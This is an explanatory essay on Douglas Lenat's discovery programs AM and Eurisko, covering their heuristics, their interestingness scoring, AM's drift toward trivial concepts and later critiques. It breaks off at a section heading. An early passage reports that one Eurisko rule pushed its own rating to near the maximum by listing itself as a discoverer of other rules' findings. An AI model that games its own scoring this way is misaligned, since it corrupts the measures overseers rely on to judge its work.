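# Interestingness and self-awarded credit in Lenat's discovery programs AM and Eurisko

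## What were AM and Eurisko?

AM and Eurisko were computer programs that chose their own research topics rather than working on a fixed problem. Douglas Lenat (1950–2023), an American computer scientist, wrote both at Stanford University. He wrote AM in 1975 and 1976, and Eurisko from 1976 into the early 1980s. AM explored elementary mathematics. Eurisko started with the same mathematics and moved on to other fields, including designing fleets for a war game and laying out microchips. Each program had many rules of thumb for doing research. Some proposed new ideas and others rated how interesting or useful those ideas were, and the program spent its computing time where the ratings were highest.

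AM progressed from sets to numbers to primes, then spent more and more of its time on trivial concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. In Eurisko, one rule's rating rose almost to the maximum because the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers of other rules' findings. These episodes matter because each program evaluated its own discoveries.

### What Lenat set out to do

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based on interviews with Lenat, traces AM to his disappointment with an earlier program, Beings. As a doctoral student in the early 1970s, Lenat worked on programs that write programs, and Beings was his first. It consisted of about a hundred small routines, each imitating an expert ("Psychologist", "Loop Expert"), which broadcast requests to one another until they had produced a finished program. As a test, Lenat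 had them write a well-known program that learned to recognise arches built from toy blocks. They wrote it perfectly but could write nothing else, because he had given each expert only the few facts needed for that job. He concluded that having a specific target "makes it too easy to get there", so he decided to give his next program, AM, no target.

Mathematics suited that plan. As Lenat (1979) points out in *AM article for AI Handbook*, it involves no faulty instruments. A programmer who knows some mathematics can also find rules of thumb by looking at his own habits. And a mathematician may drop a line of work whenever it turns dull, since no particular discovery is the goal. Lenat saw a drawback in this freedom, because the program might abandon every theory at the first hard obstacle.

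Most earlier programs in the field were theorem provers, which searched for a chain of deductions from the axioms to a statement supplied by a person. Lenat wanted AM to do a different part of a mathematician's job, which his doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes as proposing "interesting new concepts and plausible hypotheses connecting them". AM had no way to prove anything. It concluded that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes by testing a couple of dozen numbers and amending the statement to exclude 0 and 1, where it failed.

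People who heard about the program sometimes missed this distinction. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls meeting Lenat at the start of the 1980s and hearing that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. Wolfram, who had just built a system for symbolic mathematics, was dismissive and asked, "What did you put in? What did you get out?" Other researchers soon raised the same questions in print.

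### The chronology

Lenat conceived AM in the autumn of 1974 and coded it in the summer of 1975. Stanford's library keeps a printout of the program from that December, Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975). Interlisp is a dialect of Lisp, the programming language he used for both AM and Eurisko. The thesis followed in July 1976. According to Johnson, Lenat was already working on Eurisko by the time Stanford accepted the thesis.

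Eurisko took much longer. Its main papers appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982 and 1983. In August 1984 the same journal published a critique of AM by Ritchie and Hanna (1984), who complained that the program's techniques remained somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. That year Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a computer can reason with. He worked on it for decades.

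### How AM stored an idea

AM kept each idea as a concept, a data structure with about 25 labelled fields. The thesis calls these fields facets; Lenat's later papers, and most people since, call them slots. The thesis prints the concept "Prime numbers" as it stood after AM had worked on it for a while. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | the number of divisors of x is 2 |
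| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Non-examples | 0 and 1 (borderline cases), 12 |
| Generalizations | numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
| Specializations | odd primes; prime pairs (two primes that differ by 2) |
| Conjectures | unique factorization; Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) |
| Interest | conjectures that tie primes to multiplication or to divisors |
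| Worth | 800 |

The Interest slot describes what would make a finding about primes interesting. The Worth slot holds a number from 0 to 1000, the program's estimate of how valuable the concept is, which changes as results come in. Lenat (1982) reproduces another version of the same concept in *The Nature of Heuristics*. That version also records that AM created the concept on 19 March 1976, at 18:45, by applying a particular rule to the concept "Divisors-of".

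### Heuristics

That rule was a heuristic, which Lenat first defines loosely as a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions or warn against implausible ones. He then tightens the definition by requiring an IF part that limits when the heuristic applies. Without one, a maxim such as "Compose two operations and study the result" applies everywhere, and a program that followed it would generate far too many combinations to study. Lenat calls such a maxim an explosive. AM's version of the composition rule fires only if both operations already have high Worth, the outputs of one largely fit the inputs of the other, and some further connection links the two.

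The program reached the primes through a heuristic for studying extremes. If an operation f turns things of kind A into things of kind B, and some things of kind B are extreme, the program should define and study the members of A that f turns into those extremes. For example, f could be "Divisors-of", which turns 6 into the set {1, 2, 3, 6}. The extreme sets are the very small ones, so the rule yields four new groups: numbers with no divisors, one divisor, two divisors (the primes) and three divisors.

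The rule does not refer to primes, or to numbers at all. Lenat applies it by hand to "Employed-as", the relation between people and their jobs, and gets the unemployed and the people with two jobs. His argument needed this generality, because writing a rule that could help in only one situation would have amounted to supplying the answer in advance.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown divide the heuristics into those that steered the program towards topics, experiments and definitions, and those that evaluated the results for utility and "interestingness". A judgement of interestingness could raise a concept's Worth and so make the program more likely to keep working on it.

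### Tasks and the agenda

AM worked by carrying out small tasks, a typical one being "fill in examples of primes." It kept the waiting tasks on a list called the agenda, and attached to each the reasons that heuristics had supplied for doing it. The reasons were English sentences, but AM could not interpret them; it could only check whether two of them were the same. It used the reasons to compute each task's priority, a single number that determined its place on the list. AM then repeatedly took the top task and ran the heuristics relevant to it. Lenat stresses that the program's control consisted entirely of this loop.

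Lenat prints a lightly edited record of the tasks around the discovery of primes. Task 65 was to fill in examples of "Divisors-of". Three reasons were attached to the task: AM had no examples yet, the related concept of multiplication had become very interesting, and AM had just been working on divisors. The program found 26 examples in 9.2 seconds.

Task 66 was to consider numbers with very few divisors. AM found no number with none and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, saw no pattern in them, and set up a new concept for them anyway. It also found eleven with three divisors, and here it did find a pattern. The method was simple. AM picked one of the eleven, 49, and looked up which other concepts had 49 as an example. There were two, odd numbers and perfect squares. It then tried both on the other ten numbers, and only "perfect square" survived. (The number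 4, with divisors 1, 2 and 4, rules out "odd".)

That surprise led to Task 67, in which AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two divisors, and squaring a number with two divisors always gave one with three. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand, and raised its rating of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600 and of "numbers with three divisors" from 200 to 700. The user then typed in the name "Primes" for the numbers with two divisors.

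A heuristic could do three kinds of thing when it ran. It could fill a slot, as when AM looked through its known numbers for examples of primes. It could create a concept, as the rule about extremes did. Or it could add a new task to the agenda, along with a reason. For instance, one rule proposed generalizing a concept that had very few examples, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting.

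Lenat attached each of AM's heuristics to the most general concept it applied to. On each task, AM tried only the heuristics it found by following links from the concept at hand up through its generalizations. For primes, it would look at the heuristics attached to "Primes", then at those for numbers, and so on up to "Anything". A newly created concept therefore had heuristics from the start, but they were general ones written for other concepts.

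### What AM started with, and what it aimed at

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as set union, equality and the deletion of an element, with most of their slots blank. He also gave it about 250 heuristics. (The count is 250 or 242 in different places in the thesis, and 243 in the 1982 paper.) The initial concepts included no numbers and no notion of proof. In the run that led to primes, AM defined the natural numbers during task 44 and multiplication during task 57.

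Because AM had no target theorem, it also had no external measure of success. Lenat writes that AM's "sole aim" is to maximise the interestingness of its activities, which he equates with the priority ratings of the top tasks on its agenda. He says it does not matter which definitions or conjectures AM finds or misses, so long as it spends its time on plausible tasks. In a footnote he adds that AM counts a reason as good if and only if a heuristic identifies it as good. The quality of the search therefore depended on the heuristics Lenat had supplied, which AM had almost no way of improving while it ran.

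### How Eurisko differed

Lenat came to see the main obstacle as AM's inability to create good new heuristics to go with the concepts it kept creating. Rules written for sets gave poor guidance about numbers. His remedy was to turn each heuristic from a piece of Lisp code into a full concept with its own slots, which he described while the work was under way as "the only real change".

In Eurisko, a heuristic was a unit, the same kind of object as "Prime numbers". It had slots for its conditions, actions, Worth, origin and average running time. Since heuristics worked by reading and changing slots, they could now work on each other. One of Eurisko's rules proposes trying to generalize any operator that has often been used successfully. In AM's world, that operator could be an operation such as multiplication. Eurisko could also apply the rule to a heuristic with a good record, which would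 produce a new heuristic for the program to try out, rate and keep or delete. Lenat reports in *EURISKO*, the main paper on the program, that he did not distinguish between rules and rules about rules.

This was far harder than he had expected. For years nearly all the altered heuristics were useless, because each rule still consisted of two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and a random change to a large block usually breaks it. Lenat made progress by splitting the blocks into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. He also stored the program's control loop as units, hoping Eurisko would learn to improve it, but its attempts always ended in bugs.

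Every unit also had a slot for its creator. Johnson reports that all of these slots contained Lenat's name when Eurisko began work on the war game, and that as the program ran, more and more of them named the heuristic that had produced the unit. The program's heuristics could write in the creator slot as they could in any other.

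## What did AM find, and where did it go astray?

The fullest record of AM at work is a list of 256 tasks from a single run, perhaps the program's best overall in Lenat's view. The list makes AM look slightly better than it was, because he left out some of the duller tasks. It also lacks the few discoveries he valued most, which AM made in other runs.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM spent its first forty tasks on sets, lists and bags (a bag is unordered, like a set, but can hold the same item several times). At task 41 it looked for examples of equality by comparing random pairs of these collections, and found hardly any. That triggered the heuristic that proposes generalizing a concept with very few examples. The heuristic assigns a stronger reason to the proposal when successes are rarer. In Lenat's illustration, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds two equal. The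 reason's strength is three times the number of failures per success, or 3 × 242/2 = 363 out of 1000.

One of AM's generalizations of equality was "same size". AM then used an operation called Canonize, which looks for a standard form such that two collections have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. The standard forms it found were bags containing only copies of the symbol T. A bag of five T's is the number five in tally marks, so by task 44 AM had the natural numbers.

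AM arrived at arithmetic by applying the old bag operations to these new bags. Pooling two bags of T's is addition. Multiplication appeared at task 57, from an operation that replaces every item in one bag with a copy of a second bag and pools the results. AM later reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. The definitions did not show that these operations were the same, so AM counted their agreement as a surprise and raised multiplication's Worth. AM also defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, but it found no pattern in the examples and never returned to it.

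Running multiplication backwards gave an operation that lists every way of factoring a number. For 12 it returns (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). AM searched these lists for patterns the same way it had for the numbers with three divisors. In the more detailed record of another run, AM drew 13 conjectures from the factorings of 12, and only two held for all 26 numbers it had examples for. These were that the list always includes the number by itself and that it always includes a factoring into primes. AM made the prime factorings a separate concept and found that each number had just one, which is the unique factorisation theorem.

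AM did the same with addition, listing the ways to write a number as a sum, and reached Goldbach's conjecture. When AM had earlier created the primes from "Divisors-of", a heuristic added a note to their Interest slot that conjectures linking them to multiplication or division would be natural and probably useful. Unique factorisation fit that description, but Goldbach's conjecture concerns addition, so AM printed a warning predicting that it would be "cute but useless". Lenat agreed, though the rule behind the warning was based only on where the concept of primes had come from.

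AM did less well with its next concept, numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. It found eleven examples but no pattern, and marked the concept to be forgotten unless a connection turned up soon. AM had missed that the odd numbers in this group are exactly the odd primes plus 2, since an odd number can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2. Lenat repeated the session with a user telling AM to keep going, and it then found the relationship.

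Lenat says the discoveries he reports came from unguided runs, and nobody chose AM's tasks in the best run. But the user supplied a better algorithm at three points, because AM's own procedures for finding square roots, factorings and divisors were too slow. The work on primes came after all three.

### Two ideas Lenat had not expected

Lenat singles out two of AM's ideas as new to him. One was to study numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Mathematicians call such numbers highly composite, though AM's name for them was "maximally divisible numbers."

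Lenat was unhappy to see AM spending time on highly composite numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. But AM had recorded several reasons for studying these numbers. They were the opposite extreme from the primes, which had already proved interesting, they had a simple definition, and they were neither very common nor very rare. AM factored them into primes and found a regularity, which Lenat then developed by hand into a small theory. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity, though Ramanujan used different methods and his results only partly overlapped with Lenat's.

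This is the best evidence in favor of AM's ratings, since they kept the program on a topic that Lenat would have dropped. But Lenat says that AM thought of a couple of great concepts and could not develop them well, and that a person had to finish the work.

The other idea came from an experiment in plane geometry. Lenat spent about twenty hours adding points, lines, angles, triangles and the relevant kinds of equality, giving AM definitions for them but no new heuristics. AM went on to define congruent and similar triangles. It also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture, showing that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees. Lenat calls this use "admittedly esoteric at best". He considered it more important that heuristics he had written with sets in mind worked on triangles unchanged.

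### Lenat's tally

Lenat estimated that AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged some 130 of them acceptable, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". Elsewhere in the thesis he gives a similar tally of 25 winning, 100 acceptable and 60 losing concepts. These total 185, which matches the growth from 115 starting concepts to about 300 at the end of a run.

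Lenat (1977) later wrote, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, that AM rediscovers "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. This is hard to reconcile with AM's output. The program defined only about 200 concepts in all, a third of which were losers, and closer to 25 were well known and useful.

One of the losers combined "insert an item into a set" with "test whether two things are equal". The resulting operation is valid but useless. Given the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, it compares the first two, finds them different, and inserts the answer, False, into the third, which produces {False, 5, 6}.

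Lenat alone judged AM's concepts. He counted a concept as "acceptable" if one could defend AM's reasoning in exploring it at all, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the concept led anywhere. He also reports that the losers ended with much lower Worths than the winners, and concludes that AM judged its own concepts quite well. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules that set the Worths came largely from Lenat's introspection about what makes mathematics interesting, and he also decided which concepts were good. A panel of mathematicians rating the 200 concepts without seeing the Worths would have been a much better test. Lenat thought comparisons with mathematicians were desirable but beyond the scope of the project.

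### How the bad ideas got through

Some of AM's failures were trivial sets, such as the even primes (only 2) and the numbers with exactly one divisor (only 1). The second came from the heuristic about extremes, which created a concept for each extreme case before anyone knew how many members it had. The new concept's starting Worth was averaged mainly from the concepts that gave rise to it. Lenat does not say which heuristic produced the even primes, but it could have been the one that creates a concept for the overlap when some members of one concept also belong to another.

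AM did have rules for catching such cases. Under one, a concept was boring if several attempts had turned up only a couple of examples. Under another, AM could generalize a concept with too few members, forget it, or replace it with a single statement such as "1 is the only number with one divisor". AM could apply these rules only after it had set up the concept and searched for examples. In the best run, it spent one task on the numbers with one divisor and one on the numbers with none before lowering the Worth of both concepts, which a mathematician would have dismissed in a moment.

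A second type of failure came from applying operations to themselves. Compose joins two operations into one, so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second. To find examples of Compose, AM needed two good operations to join, and Compose was itself highly rated, so AM composed Compose with Compose. It could then compose the result with itself, producing an unwieldy operation that takes five operations as input and chains them together.

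The conditions in AM's composition rule did not prevent this. Compose takes operations as inputs and produces another operation, so every result can be used as an input again.

In the third failure, AM kept combining the definition of "empty set" with the definitions of other concepts, and the result was always the empty set. Lenat writes that AM became "very excited" about this, by which he means that the top task on the agenda had a priority of 700 or more. AM treated each case as a new finding and looked for more, though a person would have seen after a few cases that the result had to be the same every time.

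He does not name the rule responsible, but AM had one that would produce this behaviour. It raised a concept's interestingness whenever AM derived the concept again in a new way. That rule suits multiplication, which can be reached through several quite different constructions. Different derivations of the empty set agree automatically, and the rule could not distinguish this from the agreement found with multiplication.

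Lenat dealt with the loops by adding a heuristic that treated any regular behaviour as a sign of a probable fiasco. He says it halted most of them. He had to write it carefully because an earlier patch encouraged AM to continue what it was doing, while this one had to keep it from continuing too long. Before the earlier patch, AM had been switching back and forth between topics, such as primes and maximally divisible numbers, because work on any topic has dull stretches in which another topic's tasks move to the top of the agenda. The patch gave tasks an extra reason, "focus of attention", if they resembled the ones AM had just done.

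AM had no general way to decide that a topic was a waste of time. Reasons could only raise a task's priority, and no heuristic could supply a reason against a task. AM also had very few rules for judging a concept uninteresting. It usually moved away from a bad concept because it had better reasons to work on others. The bad concept's Worth slowly fell, and AM deleted the concept if its Worth dropped below a threshold and memory had run out, which did not happen until near the end of a run.

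### What happened when Lenat changed the scoring

Lenat tested how much AM's behaviour depended on its numbers by altering different parts of the scheme it used to compute a task's priority. AM combined the strengths of the task's reasons and multiplied the result by a weighted average of Worths, in which the concept's own Worth counted for half.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start all 115 concepts at a Worth of 200 (normally 100 to 600), then let the Worths move | Major discoveries took about three times as long. The delay shrank as the run went on. |
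| Hold the 115 starting concepts at 200 throughout | The delay still shrank. |
| Hold every concept at 200, including new ones | The delay grew as the run went on. Lenat mentions a factor of five. |
| Pick at random from the top 20 tasks | Major discoveries took about three times as much computing time. |
| Alternate between the top task and a random one | The rate of discovery fell by less than half. |
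| Pick at random from the whole agenda, never drop a task, and start all Worths at 200 | AM was at least a hundred times slower, and most new concepts were losers. |
| Set priority to 100 times the number of reasons | AM made a daring start, then neglected whole classes of tasks. |

The first three results show what Worth was for. In the first experiment AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, and it followed each productive line as usual once it had started. It took longer because it wandered between one productive line and the next. Lenat concludes that Worth mattered when AM had no specific reason to prefer one task to another. The starting values hardly mattered in the long run, because most concepts drifted back to about their usual Worths. But AM needed to be able to change the Worths of its new concepts. When it couldn't, it had no lasting record of what had turned out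 well, and it worked in short bursts with wild leaps in between.

A random pick from the top 20 lands on about the tenth-best task on average, so a threefold slowdown is mild. Lenat's explanation is that the top 20 included many good tasks, and that AM gave low-priority tasks little time, so a bad pick wasted little. The average time allotted to a task fell from about 30 seconds to 15. He was more bothered by how the program looked when it dropped a topic halfway through and returned to it a dozen tasks later. He remarks that people find a program that does something silly half the time much worse than one that is half as productive.

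So the exact order of tasks at the top of the agenda made AM look sensible but contributed less to what it found. Keeping AM away from the bottom of the agenda probably mattered much more. The experiment with the whole agenda suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Lenat changed three things at once.

The last experiment, counting reasons without weighing them, made a great difference, though Lenat had expected little. Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, while AM never chose tasks such as checking a concept's examples, because they only ever had one or two reasons. The strengths that heuristics gave to their reasons therefore carried real information, but their precise values mattered less. The heuristic that led to numbers fired when there was less than one success for every twenty failures, and Lenat could change that ratio to one in a hundred or one in four with almost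 no effect.

AM was much more sensitive to its starting concepts. When Lenat removed Equality, the program never found numbers or rediscovered equality, and it spent its time producing many boring results about different kinds of collection. He also added a concept, the Cartesian product, which takes two sets and forms every pair with one member from each. AM then found multiplication first through the new operation, since a set of three and a set of four give twelve pairs. It soon found multiplication again by its other routes, and multiplication's Worth rose even higher than usual. As a result, AM spent longer on related ideas and strayed less. The Worth of a concept thus depended partly on how many paths to it Lenat had happened to provide.

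Lenat started these informal tests as a diversion from the tedium of writing his thesis, and he describes them as few and quite incomplete. He withheld the precise figures for the main experiment on Worth because he thought they would mislead. He also decided against a systematic series of tests removing heuristics. Each would have taken an hour or two of computing time, and he doubted he would learn much from them. He would have liked to record every use of each heuristic and its eventual results, but he had woven many of them together into large pieces of code and could not easily trace them individually. The experiments therefore give considerable evidence about the arithmetic that combined AM's scores, but little about whether the rules of interestingness that supplied those scores were any good.

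### Did AM drift into triviality?

AM is usually said to have begun well and then drifted into triviality, and its best run gives this some support. AM reached Goldbach's conjecture at task 198. It spent much of the next stretch on restricted versions of multiplication, finding that multiplying by 1 changes nothing and that even numbers have even products. At task 228 it turned to compositions involving Compose, then spent 21 tasks in a row exploring what Lenat's list calls "the losing compositions just created".

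Lenat himself writes that AM's performance got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. He describes it as climbing only two levels, from sets to numbers and from numbers to primes and divisibility.

Other evidence doesn't fit so well. AM was producing losers long before it reached the primes. Task 57, which produced multiplication, also produced "a bunch of losers", and task 91 produced many more. Not all of the late results were trivial, either. At task 256, the last on the list, AM isolated the pairs of primes whose sum is also prime. One prime in such a pair has to be 2, so the other prime and the sum differ by 2. In this roundabout way, AM discovered prime pairs, which mathematicians have long studied.

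AM also spent little time on each bad concept, about 1.5 tasks compared with about twice that for each good one. But there were sixty bad concepts, which comes to 90 tasks, and a typical run had about 200. Even allowing for tasks that dealt with more than one concept, AM may have spent a large part of its run on ideas that Lenat considered worthless. He says that half of AM's adventures were poorly grounded, and that it had about twenty moments of stupid misdirection for every moment of insight.

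AM's runs stopped when it ran out of memory, after about an hour of computing and with some 300 concepts stored. Nobody knows what it would have done with more memory, but Lenat did not think memory was the main obstacle, and he noted that performance was already falling by then.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AM produced bad ideas steadily from early on and found fewer good new ones over time. It does not show that AM came to prefer trivial concepts. The low Worths of the losers suggest that AM usually marked them down after spending some time on them.

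### Lenat's explanation in 1976

Lenat blamed the decline on the lack of good heuristics for AM's new concepts, which had only the general rules they inherited. Those rules were very general, and the top tenth of the concepts held 73 per cent of them. When AM worked on numbers, it had to rely on rules about objects in general.

AM could hardly write new heuristics for itself. At most it could fill in a template that Lenat had supplied, which is how the primes got the note in their Interest slot about multiplication and division. It could not write a new formula for the strength of a reason, because Lenat had written each of those by hand. It also could not easily analyse its own heuristics, because Lenat had allowed the IF part of each one to be almost any piece of Lisp code. He admits that he had not foreseen that the program would need to do this.

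AM also had a problem that better programming would not fix. Lenat writes that heuristics are rarely more than "compiled hindsight". A rule for telling good ideas about primes from bad ones sums up experience of working with primes. AM had no such experience when it first defined primes, yet it had to decide then how much effort to spend on them.

Lenat described one attempt to get round this as a flop. Each concept originally had a slot for intuitions, which were small simulations of physical situations. AM could run experiments in them, much as a child learns about quantity from a seesaw or a balance. Lenat removed the simulations because he could simulate so little of the world that AM found only the relationships he had foreseen.

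Lenat thought AM needed heuristics that could create other heuristics, and he was hopeful about finding them. His intuition was that the "right" ten could make up for the lack. In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, he gave the same explanation but now referred to AM's "ultimate failure".

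## Did the interestingness rules earn the credit for AM's results?

In 1976, Lenat attributed AM's decline to a lack of good heuristics about numbers. This explanation depends on the assumption that AM's good heuristics about sets had produced its earlier successes. In their 1984 critique, Ritchie and Hanna doubted that anyone could establish from the thesis that they had. By then Lenat had a new explanation, in which he gave much of the credit to the programming language.

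### The critique

Ritchie and Hanna began by criticizing AI research in general. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, had mocked a "look-ma-no-hands" style of work, in which a researcher wrote a large program and published one or two impressive results from it. Researchers had since begun to state the principles behind their programs as well. But Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that these principles might not match the program in detail, and that some writers played down or concealed the mismatch. Readers then accepted the principles because the program worked, and nobody examined them in any other way.

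The theory behind AM was that its control loop was very simple, so any intelligence it showed had to come from the heuristics. The critics suspected that the real control structure was more complicated, in which case code that Lenat had not described might have done some of the work he credited to the rules. It was also unclear exactly what the rules did, because the thesis lists them in English. Rule 74, for example, is that a nonconstructive existence conjecture (a conjecture that something exists, with no method for finding it) is interesting. A reader cannot tell from this how AM recognised such a conjecture or how much interest it assigned. Nobody could check the code, because Lenat had not published it.

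Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, nearly two years before the journal printed the critique. He answered the detailed questions one by one:

| Ritchie and Hanna's point | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| How did AM handle the rules that suggest new tasks? | He kept them all on one long list. When the priority of the top task fell below a slowly varying threshold, AM ran every rule on the list. |
| The rules for judging interest should have been stored as rules for filling in the Worth slot. | Correct. He wished he had thought of it. |
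| How can a rule have a condition that begins "After trying to…"? | AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them a second time. It kept a detailed trace, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything. |
| What did it mean that Lenat had blended rules together? | He had often coded several cooperating rules as one lump and listed them separately in the thesis. Counted by lumps, AM had about 150 rules, not 243. |
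| Some crucial steps were obscure. | These steps were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". They built small Lisp programs and tested them. |
| What was the comment on rule 144 about? | It described the work of another rule, the one that kept AM's attention on a topic. |

Lenat admitted that the thesis was somewhat sloppy. He argued that it could not have been too sloppy, since the critics had guessed the right answer to each of their early questions. This is a weak defence, because the critics could not know their guesses were right until he told them.

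Lenat maintained that he had reported the control structure accurately and that only the rules were complicated and inadequately described. This defends the less important half of his theory. He had claimed that the rules made AM succeed, and he was now conceding that readers knew too little about them. The distinction between rules and control also means less when a rule can be a large piece of Lisp code. If three rules are written as one piece of code, the programmer has already decided the order in which they act and what each passes to the next, so the agenda doesn't control either.

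One of the disputed words was "hack", which Lenat had used in the thesis for certain pieces of code. A reader could suspect that he had added this code to produce a particular discovery. He explained that he meant knowledge about writing Interlisp programs, none of it specific to mathematics. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming under Cordell Green, and Lenat now called synthesizing and testing tiny programs a fundamental source of its power.

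### The published reply

The critique and the reply appeared back to back in the same issue. Lenat wrote the reply with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, and a five-page version had already appeared at a conference in 1983. They dismissed some of the complaints as misreadings and accepted others. They conceded that the thesis had never explained precisely how AM determined that something happened "not very often" or that two concepts were "related to" each other, and that Lenat had left out many exceptional cases when he condensed large pieces of code into short English phrases. The thesis also contradicted itself, for example on whether slots had smaller slots inside them. They blamed the contradictions on daily changes to the program, whose data structures Lenat kept reworking to save a little memory. They agreed that he should have supplied the code.

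They also admitted something the critics had not asked about. While writing the paper, they had realised that the code for notions such as "similar to" and "not often" itself contained a great deal of heuristic knowledge. Lenat had written simple Lisp versions of very subtle ideas, and these were good enough because the subject was elementary mathematics. Some of AM's skill therefore lay in the code for the terms its listed rules used.

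This probably matters more for some rules than for others. Lenat found that changing the threshold for "rarely true" in the rule that led to numbers hardly affected AM, so a reader who guessed the threshold would have lost little. He reported no such test for "similar to", and a program that looks for analogies and patterns depends heavily on what it counts as similar.

Lenat and Brown estimated that a typical discovery used about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If both figures are right, the number of discoveries would be about equal to the number of heuristics, and one would expect AM to stop making discoveries after a couple of hundred. The estimate is also evidence against the suspicion that Lenat had written one rule per result. But it can only be rough, since Lenat had said in his thesis that he could not easily trace the effects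 of individual heuristics.

In the 1982 draft, Lenat wrote that he strongly agreed with the critics' moral and only wished they had dissected someone else's program. He said he would not take up their call for better reporting standards.

### AM as a writer of short programs

Lenat gave his new explanation in the 1983 paper on Eurisko. Each of AM's concepts was defined by a small Lisp program that tested whether the concept applied to an object. Lisp stores a program as a list, the same kind of structure it uses for data, so AM could take a definition apart, change a piece and run the result.

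His example is the concept of a set of sets, whose definition looks like this:

`(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set))))`

The first part inside the AND checks whether the object s meets the definition of "set", and the second checks whether every element of s does. To generalize the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List" in both places. The new program accepts lists whose elements are all lists. AM would assume that this program defined a concept similar to the old one, create an entry for it, and perhaps look for examples later.

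AM needed no understanding of sets or lists to do this, and it would have been hard to produce a concept that made no sense. Changing only the first "Set" gives lists of sets, and changing only the second gives sets of lists, which are also sensible concepts. Deleting the second part leaves the plain concept of a set.

The step that led to numbers worked in much the same way. In Lisp, the usual test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then applies the same test to the rest, until the lists run out. Two small deletions each produced a new test. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether both lists run out together, and so whether they have the same length. If the comparison of the rest is deleted instead, the test checks only whether the lists begin with the same item. A later record of the heuristic behind this step gives "same length", from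 which AM reached arithmetic, as a good example of its work and "same first element", a dead end, as a bad one.

Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs. It found so much mathematics because common mathematical functions happen to be short in Lisp, a language with roots in mathematical logic. He wrote that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked". A program that changes definitions without regard to their meaning will keep finding useful ones only if useful definitions are short.

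AM undermined this condition as it progressed. It built new definitions out of old ones, and they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A longer definition can be changed in many more ways. Suppose each part of a definition has nine possible replacements, and a useful variant requires changing two parts together, as in the step from sets of sets to lists of lists. There are 486 ways to change two parts of a four-part definition, and 63,180 ways if it has forty parts. Unless the number of useful variants grows as fast, AM will find them less and less often. The parts of a long program also depend on one another, so more of the changes break it.

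The new account only partly replaced the old one. Lenat lists four things that could have helped AM once its definitions had grown long: new ways of combining and altering concepts, new heuristics, a new language in which the definitions would be short again, or a human expert to work with. He considers the last two the most powerful and plausible, ranking them above new heuristics, the remedy he had proposed in 1976. Yet in the same paper he says that where language and subject already match, "as in AM's case", finding new heuristics appears to be the main problem. He also concedes that his argument is circular, since he uses principles drawn from AM and Eurisko to explain those same programs.

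### A third candidate for the credit

By 1987 Lenat had changed his explanation again, and blamed the programs' limits on their lack of common-sense knowledge. That October, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, posted *Lenat's AM program* to an online discussion group (Dietterich, 1987). He counted three successive explanations and complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He called AM a success as a piece of behaviour but a methodological failure.

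His own hypothesis was that AM's operators for creating concepts, such as composing two operations or inverting one, generated a space already dense in interesting mathematics, so neither the heuristics nor Lisp deserved much credit. On this view, a program that applied the operators blindly would take longer, but not hopelessly longer. It could also store its concepts in a form other than Lisp, because AM very rarely altered the inside of a definition.

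AM's best run partly supports Lenat's view of Lisp's role, since AM reached "same size" by altering a definition. But a mathematician could describe its later steps to multiplication, factoring and the primes without mentioning code. Lenat could reply that combining definitions also counts as working on Lisp programs, and that Lisp kept the combinations short. The two explanations are similar for this part of AM's work, and telling them apart would require a version of AM written in a clumsier language.

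Dietterich cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had devised operators that rediscover many of AM's concepts by brute force. They produce addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squares, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and more, without altering the definitions of the starting concepts. This is good evidence that a program can reach arithmetic without ratings of interest. It is weaker evidence about AM as a whole, because the concepts Dietterich lists are all operations and don't include primes, unique factorization or Goldbach's conjecture. Shen also chose his operators after AM's results were known.

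Blind search can also go only so far. Ken Haase of MIT, who had partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, explains why in *Discovery Systems* (1987). If a program combines a fixed stock of concepts once, the number of results is a polynomial in the size of the stock, and a computer can list them all. For example, an operator that joins any two of AM's 115 starting concepts gives 13,225 combinations. But a discovery program has to build on its own results, and applying the same operator again to everything it now has gives about 178 million. Dietterich could therefore be right about AM's search, which Lenat himself described as covering only two levels, and still be wrong about any program that went much further.

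### What Lenat supplied

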